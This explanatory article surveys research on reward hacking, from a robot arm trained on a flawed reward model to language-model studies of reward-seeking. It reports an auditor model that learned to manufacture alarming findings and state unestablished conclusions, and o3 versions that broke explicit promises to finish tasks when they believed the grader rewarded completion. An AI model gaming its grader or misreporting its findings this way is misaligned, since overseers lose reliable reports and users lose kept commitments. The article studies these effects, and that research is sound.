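Anyone who measures the true reward can see it fall, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a failure that can grow while the success rate improves. They used Robometer, a reward model that estimates from video the probability that a robot followed its instruction.

A simulated arm was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Its initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened only the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the policy further on different rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

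| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training on Robometer therefore led to a wrong-drawer failure rate 9.2 percentage points higher than training on the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. The reward is the likely cause, because the setup was otherwise identical and Luo and colleagues repeated each kind of training five times. The effect carried over to a real arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% with the initial policy, 10.0% after training on task completion and 24.2% after training on Robometer.

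Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. However, most failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognise. A success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, but wrong-drawer failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. The ideal result is

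new share ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace, even if success scores higher still. The next table applies the formula to the drawer policy's starting shares, with invented scores. Ordinary failures score 0.10 throughout.

| Optimisation | Success scores 0.60, wrong drawer 0.55 | Success scores 0.55, wrong drawer 0.60 |
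|---|---|---|
| None | 17% success, 14% wrong | 17% success, 14% wrong |
| Weak (β = 0.5) | 31%, 23% | 28%, 26% |
| Medium (β = 0.1) | 66%, 33% | 42%, 56% |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 94%, 6% | 9%, 91% |

With weak optimisation, the columns look alike because successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace ordinary failures. One starts to displace the other only under strong optimisation, when a small difference in score determines whether wrong-drawer failures nearly disappear or become the main outcome. In the right-hand column, success rises and then collapses, as Goodhart's law predicts.

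The rule needs only examples from the initial policy, so a designer can apply it before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The researchers made the repair in the drawer table's last row by re-rendering each video so that any object not named in the instruction was back in its original place. The robot then gets no credit for moving the wrong object.

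A hand-written reward can have the same effect. If most of a two-legged robot's early attempts end in falls, hopping and walking both score far above the average attempt, so both become more common. A designer who tracks only how often the robot stays up and reaches its target speed will see steady improvement.

### Is reward a goal or a training signal?

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for more capable AI. One view is that the same failure recurs at every scale, so a system that is better at finding high scores will also be better at finding ones that come from unintended behaviour. For example, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When rewarded for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a planted behaviour, the model learned to manufacture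 alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on a judge's comparison of pairs of investigations were more robust, but the training also had to include harmless models to keep false alarms rare.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a trained system does not necessarily want reward just because training selects for it. Reward changes a policy by strengthening whatever preceded it, so the resulting policy may earn a lot of reward without representing reward.

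For walking robots, Turner's point is correct. The two-legged robot's policy receives joint angles and velocities as inputs, but not its reward. If the designer deleted the reward function after training, a hopping robot would keep hopping. Both views are compatible with the hop, so experiments on such robots cannot settle the dispute, which is about systems that have learned they are being graded.

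*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers created a conflict by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

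One test measured how often OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise in order to complete a task, using versions of the model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the earlier version and 68 in the later one. On fourteen coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

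This is good evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, that reinforcement learning would not produce models that act on beliefs about reward. It does not show that the models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers a model that pleases its grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways the researchers did not control for.

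In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result.

Other work treats reward-seeking as one trait among many and examines what makes a trait spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a toy model in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait still becomes more common if it tends to accompany good quality, and rarer if it tends to accompany poor quality. A trait that no action displays cannot spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict how a language model's behaviours change, based on how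 common each behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Under this framework, thinking about the grader will spread if it is already present and earns more reward than simply doing the task.

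*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, unlike a habit suited to only one. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking takes over even when it starts out very rare. The o3 results fit this hypothesis but do not test it, because they come from successive stages of one training run. A direct test would compare runs that use the same amount of compute but different numbers of tasks.
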